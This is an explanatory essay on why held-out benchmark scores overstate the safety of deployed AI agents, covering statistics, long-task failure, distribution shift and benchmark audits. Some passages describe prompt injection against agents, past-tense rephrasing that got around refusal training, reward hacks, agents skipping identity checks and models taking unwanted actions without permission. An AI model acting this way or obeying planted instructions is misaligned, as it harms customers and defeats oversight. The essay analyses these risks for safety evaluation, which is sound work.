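# Evaluation as a safety requirement for AI agents that act in the real world

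## What does a held-out test score say about an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agents now issue refunds, where a chatbot could only explain the refund policy, and they also change databases, run code and drive cars. Their mistakes take effect directly, often with no one checking first. Developers therefore test agents before release, and they often report the result as the share of test tasks the agent solved, which has an exact but narrow statistical meaning.

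### Models, agents and deployed systems

Researchers have never settled on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four criteria instead of choosing a definition. A product had to operate with little human oversight and pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as produce text, and had to cope with new and loosely specified tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent more loosely as a system that works autonomously towards goals, uses tools, and runs in a loop to make one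 decision after another.

A hypothetical customer-service agent can issue refunds, change bookings and delete accounts. The Index would exclude it because it is built for a single domain. It still meets the Network's definition of an agent, and it could delete a customer's account by mistake.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It passes the customer's message to the model, carries out whatever tool call the model produces (such as looking up an order), returns the result, and repeats until the job is over. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps on one task. For a simple refund, the agent might read the complaint, find the order, check the policy, confirm the customer's identity, issue the refund and write to the customer.

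*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A test can grade an agent's final result, the steps it took, or both. Grading only the result can miss serious errors. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe an agent that was asked whether average Airbnb prices differed between New York's boroughs. It fetched the averages and standard deviations but not the number of listings, then ran a statistical test using the number of boroughs, five, as the sample size. The code ran without an error and the answer looked plausible, but the calculation was meaningless, and a grader who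 checked only the average prices would have missed this. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test grades both the steps and the result. It checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was at most 100, and that the payment went through, while a second AI model rates how clearly the agent explained the resolution.

Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, so a test of the model alone does not evaluate the agent. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) also count the prompt format, the model's settings and the environment it runs in as part of what a test measures. They say a task may fail because of an ambiguous instruction or a broken test set-up, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

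The deployed system also includes the permissions that the company grants and the people who use the agent. Suppose the company tests its agent with a clerk approving every refund, then launches it with the power to pay refunds by itself. The score would be the same because the model and the scaffold are the same, but errors that the clerk would have stopped now reach customers. Similarly, Jackson and Khan argue that an agent that drafts emails for review and an agent that sends them could score identically on a fixed benchmark. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people might lose control of AI systems, lists tools, users, permissions and incentives among the things that benchmarks may leave out.

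Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an agent before it is allowed to act on real people or systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this important for agents and adds that it requires different methods from those used for ordinary models. It may also be getting harder to do well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion about safety testing for general-purpose AI as a whole. Outsiders can't easily tell how much pre-deployment evaluation developers do. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they examined, though some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

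### Why developers keep test data apart

A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The practice took hold in the late 1980s at DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had for decades funded research on machine translation and computer vision that promised a lot, and it wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), it moved researchers to concrete problems with public data and scored their systems on other data that was new to the systems. In MNIST, a famous benchmark of this type, the task is to name the digit in a small image of handwriting, and current methods get about 99.87% of the images right.

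Agents also have benchmarks, such as τ-bench, in which one AI model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and the agent under test tries to handle the customer's request. NIST, the US standards agency, covers both language models and agent systems in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of evaluation.

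Testing on unseen data is essential because without it, nobody could tell learning from memorization. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training data and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced every label in a standard image collection with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in the pictures could now predict the labels, yet ordinary neural networks trained with the usual settings fitted the scrambled training set perfectly.

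A network trained on randomly labeled images can do no better than guess on new ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares training on true labels with training on random labels. Training error is low in both cases, but test error is low with true labels and high with random ones. A network can therefore get a perfect training score without learning anything useful. Held-out accuracy, the share of tasks solved among those kept out of training, reveals this failure.

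Even when a team keeps the test tasks out of the training data, it can still tune its system to the test by consulting it too often. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) passes on the advice to lock the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work. If a team tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will overstate how good the version is. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of an agent, each with a 4% chance of failing any given task, and runs them all on the same 1,000 tasks. Through luck alone, the best of the twenty will typically score about 97%, although every version has a true success rate of 96%.

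Test data often leaks into an agent through its prompt. A developer reads a failed test case, adds an instruction to fix it, and runs the test again. Jackson and Khan call this test contamination, and argue that the test then measures memorization even though nobody has trained the model on it. They consider switching to a stronger model comparatively safe. That seems right for a single switch, but a team that tried twenty models and kept the top scorer would be using the test to choose a model, which is the problem the textbook describes.

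The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three groups before starting. Evaluators closely examine a few tasks, perhaps two to five, to see how the model behaves. They use 70 to 80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and settings, and leave the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final measurement. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a team with very many tasks can tune on a smaller share.

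### What the score estimates

Let s be 1 when the agent solves a task and 0 when it fails. Over n held-out tasks, the score is the plain average:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This average measures the agent's results on n particular tasks, but people want to use it to infer how the agent would do on other tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to do this. It treats the test tasks as a random sample from an unlimited, unseen population of tasks, so that the score s̄ estimates μ, the average result over that population. The score depends partly on chance, both in which tasks were sampled and in how the agent acted on each one, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

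*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of benchmark questions was partly luck. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company about to launch an agent needs the generalized figure because its customers' requests will differ from the test questions.

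Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for generalizing from the score to the population. The test data must be independent of the system under test, which is the purpose of the vault. The tasks must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers guarantees that the score converges to the true average as the test grows. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but they usually require a larger test.

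A held-out score estimates average success on tasks drawn independently from the same source as the test. If the company's test consists of refund requests that its own staff wrote in English, the score is evidence only about requests of that kind.

### A customer-service agent at 97%

The invented company holds out 1,000 tasks and runs its agent once on each. The agent solves 970, so its held-out accuracy is 97%. After launch, the agent will handle 20,000 requests a day.

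How far might 97% be from the agent's true success rate? For results that are either right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as

√( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ) = √( 0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0054

or 0.54 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which comes to about 1.1 points: from 95.9% to 98.1%. If the developers drew fresh sets of 1,000 tasks over and over, and worked out an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Precision is expensive. To halve the width of the interval, the company would need 4,000 tasks.

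Miller noted in 2024 that traditional question-and-answer tests seldom came with error bars. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates them from the table of results that a test run already produces.

A success rate of 97% means a failure rate of 3%, and 3% of 20,000 is 600 expected failures a day. The ends of the interval correspond to about 390 and 810 failures. From the test, the company can therefore expect hundreds of failures every day.

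The interval is reliable only if the tasks are independent. Miller checked this on DROP, a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage tends to get several wrong. The correct standard error was about three times the one from the simple formula. The company would have the same problem if its staff had made the 1,000 tasks by writing ten variations on each of 100 real complaints, and the agent always handled all ten variations alike. The test would then effectively contain 100 independent observations. The score would still be 97%, but the interval would be roughly three times as wide.

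The forecast of 600 failures a day, give or take 210, thus holds only if customers send the same kind of tasks as the test contained, if the results on different tasks are independent, and if the grader was correct about which tasks the agent had solved. Reading 97% as a measure of safety also assumes that all errors are equally serious, because the score counts a booking moved to the wrong day and a wrongly deleted account as one failure each. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that a rule for acting on a score has to reflect utility, meaning what the good and bad results are worth to the people concerned. All four conditions are doubtful for an agent that acts on real bookings, payments and accounts.

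## Why can an agent with high accuracy still be unsafe to deploy?

If a company's customer-service agent fails about 600 times a day, the type of failure determines whether the company can tolerate it. Sending 600 clumsy emails would be a nuisance, but deleting that many accounts would probably put the company out of business.

### Accuracy counts every failure alike

Engineers commonly define risk as probability times severity, where severity is how much harm a failure does. An agent can fail in several ways, so its expected loss on one request is a sum over the kinds of failure:

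expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Here p is the probability of each kind of failure and c is its cost.

Suppose the company is choosing between two agents. Agent A fails on 3% of requests, and each failure costs $5 to fix. Agent B fails this way on 2% of requests, but in 1 request out of 10,000 it also deletes the wrong account, which costs $50,000.

A: 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 dollars a request

B: 0.02 × 5 + 0.0001 × 50,000 = 0.10 + 5.00 = 5.10 dollars a request

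Agent B is more accurate than Agent A, at 97.99% against 97%, but its expected loss is 34 times as high. Over a day of 20,000 requests, A's errors cost about $3,000 and B's about $102,000. Nearly all of B's loss comes from deleting an average of two accounts. B would be cheaper than A only if it deleted an account less than once in a million requests, or once every 50 days. The company is unlikely to notice the problem in its 1,000-task test, because B has about a 90% chance of finishing the test without deleting an account.

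*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also bases its safety score on the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the violations. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average.

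Expected loss is also an average, so the same worry applies to it. A firm that can absorb ten thousand losses of $5 may not survive one loss of $50,000, even though the totals are equal. Aviation regulators therefore limit the probability of the worst event directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Some harms also have no obvious price. The $50,000 figure for a lost account is a guess, and another company's estimate might be ten times higher or lower.

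The company could fix agent B without making it more accurate. If it withdrew B's permission to delete accounts, B's expected loss would fall to about $0.10 per request, which is lower than A's. B's accuracy might even drop a little, since it could no longer carry out the deletions that customers wanted.

### Errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can still fail at most long tasks. If a task has n steps, every step has to succeed, and the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

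The company's test consists mostly of refunds that take about six steps. A success rate of 97% over six steps corresponds to roughly 99.5% per step. If the company later asks the agent to rebook a tour party, which takes sixty steps, the same rate per step gives a success rate of 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the agent would fail about a quarter of these jobs.

Counting steps is awkward, because one person's single step is another's five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task by the time a human needs for it. The hazard rate is then the chance that the agent fails in the next minute's worth of human work, given that it has not failed yet. Ord proposed that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. Success then halves with every fixed increase in length:

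S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The length of task that an agent can do with some higher success rate p follows from the same formula:

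Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

An agent's horizon for 80% success is about a third of T₅₀, the length of task it can complete half the time. For 90% success it is about a seventh of T₅₀, and for 99% about a seventieth. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On Ord's formula, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

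### How well the half-life model fits

Ord fitted the model to METR's early results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and offered it as a rough regularity. Later evidence suggests that it overestimates success on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

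In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The number s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon, that is about seven seconds of human work, compared with two minutes under the half-life model.

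The seven seconds is only a rough estimate, since Ord calls horizons at the 99% level "deeply uncertain". He notes that the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This is unfortunate for anyone deploying an agent, because 99% is nearer than 50% to the reliability a company needs.

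METR's latest data are also weak at long time horizons. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

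A k below 1 can result from mixing tasks of different difficulty in the same curve, so it does not show that an agent that has survived the first hour has become less likely to fail. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure in every ten minutes of work and the other half carry a 50% chance. Over the first ten minutes, 25.5% of attempts fail. In the next ten minutes, 17% of the surviving attempts fail, and in the ten after that, 11%. The failure rate falls because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail early, even though no task gets easier.

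A curve like METR's is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. More data of the same kind can't rule it out, but repeating each task helps. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, two attempts at the same task both succeed 50% of the time, but if every task is a coin toss, they both succeed 25% of the time. GPT-5 falls in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest.

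Zhao found no falling hazard in the repeated attempts in METR's data. For some of the strongest models the hazard appeared to rise, but only if the opening steps of a long task are assumed to be as hard as the same steps in a short task.

Zhao then tested that assumption and found that it can fail. The task was a chain of simple arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous answer by one number from a list and adding another. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs, or 87%. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573 of 800 runs, or 72%. Under the half-life model, the predicted success rate for all 48 steps is 87% squared, or 76%, which is higher than the rate Qwen3-8B achieved on the first half alone.

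Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). A second model, from another developer, had a larger drop when Zhao doubled its chain from 48 steps to 96. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But they show that a model's "99% per step" is not always fixed, and that a developer who measures it on short tasks may get a figure that is too high for long ones.

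The time a human takes is also an imperfect measure of a task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that among tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose much more steeply, so a single half-life cannot describe both ranges.

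### Recovery from errors

An agent can often recover from a failed step, but all the calculations with a fixed error rate per step assume that one failure ruins the task. A coding agent, for example, runs the code, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

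METR's researchers read through failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and saw that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when their environment gave no clear feedback.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail and concludes that failures still grow faster than task length. In one study it describes, web-browsing agents succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a long history of earlier activity. The agents had mostly lost track of the goal and were repeating the same steps.

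Albayaydh and colleagues also describe TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent has to plan a trip that meets many requirements. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 60% of the time would also meet all ten only about 0.6% of the time. The best later system reached about 65%, and much of that gain came from separate software that checked the plans for errors.

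An agent's ability to recover from errors improves its accuracy more than its safety. An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can still undo it. As agents get better at recovering, the remaining failures will tend to be ones they don't notice or can't undo. For example, a customer-service agent can correct a wrong date in a booking, but it can't restore an account it deleted if there is no backup.

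### An agent's actions change what it sees next

An agent's mistakes affect its later steps, whereas in an ordinary test of an image classifier, a wrong answer on one picture has no effect on the next. If the customer-service agent opens the wrong order at step two, the address, price and payment history it reads afterwards all belong to somebody else.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They considered a program that learns to imitate an expert from recordings, such as a steering program trained on a human driver. Let ε be the program's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. They proved that

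cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

The square arises because the program has T chances to leave the expert's path, and each departure can spoil up to T steps. At each step, the chance of leaving is about ε. Once the program has left, it may face situations that the expert's recordings don't cover, such as driving with two wheels on the grass, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

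If a program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and cannot recover, every step after its first error is also wrong. On average, it makes about 0.055 wrong steps in a 10-step task and about 4.9 in a 100-step task, which is about ninety times as many for a task ten times as long. If each error spoiled only one step, the average would grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

A fixed test set built from the expert's recordings would miss the difference. The program would have to choose the next action only in situations that the expert had reached, so it would score 99.9% on both short and long tasks. The company would make this mistake if it tested its agent on its human clerks' records, showing the agent each case as the clerk had left it and checking whether the agent chose the same next step.

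Ross and Bagnell's result is an upper limit on error, and an agent that can recover from its mistakes will do much better. In 2011, they and Geoffrey Gordon described a remedy for training. The program acts for itself, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the program learns from those examples too. The same idea applies to testing, where a benchmark with simulated customers, such as τ-bench, makes the agent deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

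Simulations of this kind usually start afresh with every task, whereas a real company's database carries over from one task to the next. If the agent changes a booking wrongly on Monday, it will be working from the wrong record on Tuesday. Deploying the agent also changes how customers behave. Once they learn that it pays out for any parcel reported as damaged, more of them will report damaged parcels, and the mix of requests will drift away from the mix in the test.

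### Requests in use differ from requests in the test

Even if the agent did not influence its customers, their requests would change with the season, the products and the news. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations an agent was tested on and those it meets in use.

A change in proportions is enough to cause trouble. Say that 90% of the company's test tasks are simple requests, of which the agent solves 99%, and 10% are disputes, of which it solves 79%. The average is

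0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.79 = 0.97

Then a storm cancels hundreds of flights, and half of the day's requests are disputes. Accuracy falls to 89%, and the expected number of failures rises from 600 to 2,200 on the day when customers most need help. The company could have predicted this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of request and recalculating the average for a day with this many disputes. This method does not work for kinds of request that the test left out.

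OpenAI drew a similar lesson from incidents with a model designed for long-running work. It paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that a model that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, and it advises that tests should match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

A subtler problem is that two systems with the same held-out score may have learned different things. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test score together do not determine which of many possible solutions the training will find. In one of their experiments, they trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the model's starting point and the order of its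 training data. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as pixelated images. The argument does not depend on the age of the models, which are now old.

The company could run into this with refunds. Suppose it trains two versions of its agent on past cases. One learns that customers may return goods within 30 days, and the other learns that they may return goods labelled "returnable" in the catalogue. In all the past cases, the label was present exactly when the 30 days had not run out, so both versions score 97% on held-out cases. Then the company redesigns its catalogue and the label disappears from some recent orders. If that affects 5% of requests, the second version wrongly refuses up to 1,000 customers a day, and the company could not have told from the held-out score which version it had.

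The company needs tasks on which the two rules give different results, such as a recent order without the label. More held-out tasks from the same source would not help, because the rules give the same result on all of them. Stress tests supply tasks that separate two rules, but only if somebody thought of the difference between them.

### A correct result can come by a forbidden route

An agent can also complete a task in a way that the company forbids. If the company grades only the final state of its database, a refund to the right customer for the right amount passes even if the agent never confirmed who was asking. If the agent skipped the identity check in 20 of the 970 tasks it solved, its score would still be 97%. In use, it would pay about 400 refunds a day without confirming the recipient's identity, and some would go to impostors, whom the test did not include.

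Grading by results can even favour the worse agent. Suppose that in 30 of the 1,000 tasks the customer cannot prove their identity, so no agent can issue the refund within the rules. A careful agent passes these cases to a clerk, while a careless one issues the refunds. If both solve all the other tasks, the careful agent scores 97% and the careless one scores 100%. A better test would count the handover as correct, but its designers would have to foresee the cases in which the agent should stop.

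The same pressure exists in training. When developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, they also reward any shortcut to a finished task that the grader fails to notice. A more capable agent can find more of these shortcuts, so there is no reason to expect the problem to fade as accuracy rises. After its incidents, OpenAI had to reduce its model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission.

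Before METR publishes a time horizon, it routinely searches the runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Rabanser and colleagues go further by counting rule violations separately from success, so a violation is recorded even when the agent completes the task.

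### Other people can choose what the agent reads

The statistics of held-out testing assume that each request is a random draw from some population. This is reasonable for customers seeking refunds, but not for someone trying to make the agent misbehave.

An agent's model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. It has to work out which parts to obey, because the company's rules, the customer's message and the contents of a web page all arrive in the same form. An attacker with no access to the company's systems can therefore write an instruction into something the agent will read, such as an order note, a product review or an attached document. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

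Suppose one odd phrase makes the agent delete an account, and the phrase appears by chance in one message out of a million. A random test of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including it. With 20,000 requests a day, the company would receive it by chance about once every 50 days. But an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every message, so the company can't use the one-in-a-million figure to predict how often accounts will be deleted.

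Attackers can also try many times. If a planted instruction works only once in 1,000 attempts, the agent resists 99.9% of the time, which would be an excellent test result. But an attacker who sends 5,000 such messages has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes.

An attacker will also aim for the failures that benefit them, which may be the most severe ones. Agent B's expected loss was 5.10 dollars only because accidental deletions were rare, happening in 1 request out of 10,000. An attacker who can trigger a deletion at will removes that protection. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures cover only natural variation and accidental faults, so an agent could do well on all of them and still be easy to hijack. To find these weaknesses, testers have to search for the most harmful inputs, as an attacker would, because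 a random sample of customers' requests will seldom contain them.

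## How far do benchmark scores depart from results in real use?

An agent that scores 97% in testing could do worse in use for any of these reasons, but a company can't tell from the reasons alone how much worse. Researchers have measured the difference in a few fields, mainly software and medicine. Some AI systems did far worse when people used them than in tests, while others did better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls the difference between pre-deployment test results and real-world results the evaluation gap, and gives three causes. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model may use a shortcut to find the right answer on a multiple-choice test. Second, benchmark scores do not reflect how different people use a system or what happens as a result. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system might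 fail. Researchers found, for example, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's training to refuse it.

Most of the measurements concern whether an AI's work was good enough to use. They provide much less evidence about rare, serious accidents.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code from that time, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Tests that the agent has not seen then check that the patch solves the problem and that the rest of the software still works.

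Real projects have a stricter standard, because the maintainers who decide which changes to accept also read the code. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they did not know which patches were written by humans.

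The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted into the project.

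The maintainers rejected some working patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected patches had passed every test but broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. Only the second group would be dangerous if an agent could change the software without review. The acceptance rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed, with poor style as their only fault.

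METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

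It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which gives no evidence of a trend.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

While METR examined patches that had passed, OpenAI examined tasks that a model kept failing and found that the benchmark was often at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

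The most common flaw was that tests required details the task didn't mention. In one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case, a human patch had fixed three separate bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

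These flaws make scores too low. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so if nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. But the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks its model had difficulty solving.

METR's results can be reconciled with OpenAI's, but the two samples are too different to give a single error rate for the benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would have accepted. OpenAI, however, examined tasks where faulty tests were most likely. Maintainers can also reject a working patch for its style, so METR's review could have missed some patches that the tests wrongly failed.

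OpenAI also found a problem that makes scores too high. The projects are public, so the original fixes can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

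GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

Overly strict tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, but a developer can't rely on the two errors to cancel out. Suppose an agent can correctly fix 70 of 100 problems. The tests reject 10 of those fixes, but the agent has memorized the answers to 10 of the 30 problems it couldn't have solved, so it scores 70%, which matches its true ability. A second agent with the same ability but no memorized answers scores 60%. A company choosing between them would see a ten-point gap that doesn't reflect any difference in ability.

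The faults can also reinforce each other. If a test accepts only one function name, an agent that remembers the name from training passes, while one that solves the problem using a different name fails. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks.

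The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two parallel reviews. One, by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken. The other, by human engineers with five reviewers per task, found 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

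If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least ten points of its score must have come from broken tasks. It could have passed them by guessing what a strict test required, by remembering the answer, or by submitting an incomplete fix that a lax test accepted. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

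For safety, an overly lax test is worse than an overly strict one because it can lead people to use a bad agent. An overly strict test makes a good agent look bad, which may waste the developer's time and money.

### Good medical answers that did not help people

A benchmark with perfect grading and no leaked answers can still mislead if it leaves out the person using the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home with symptoms and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

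Some participants could consult one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use their usual sources, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time by themselves. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

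The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many people then left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models usually offered more than one possibility, about a third of them correct, and people were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

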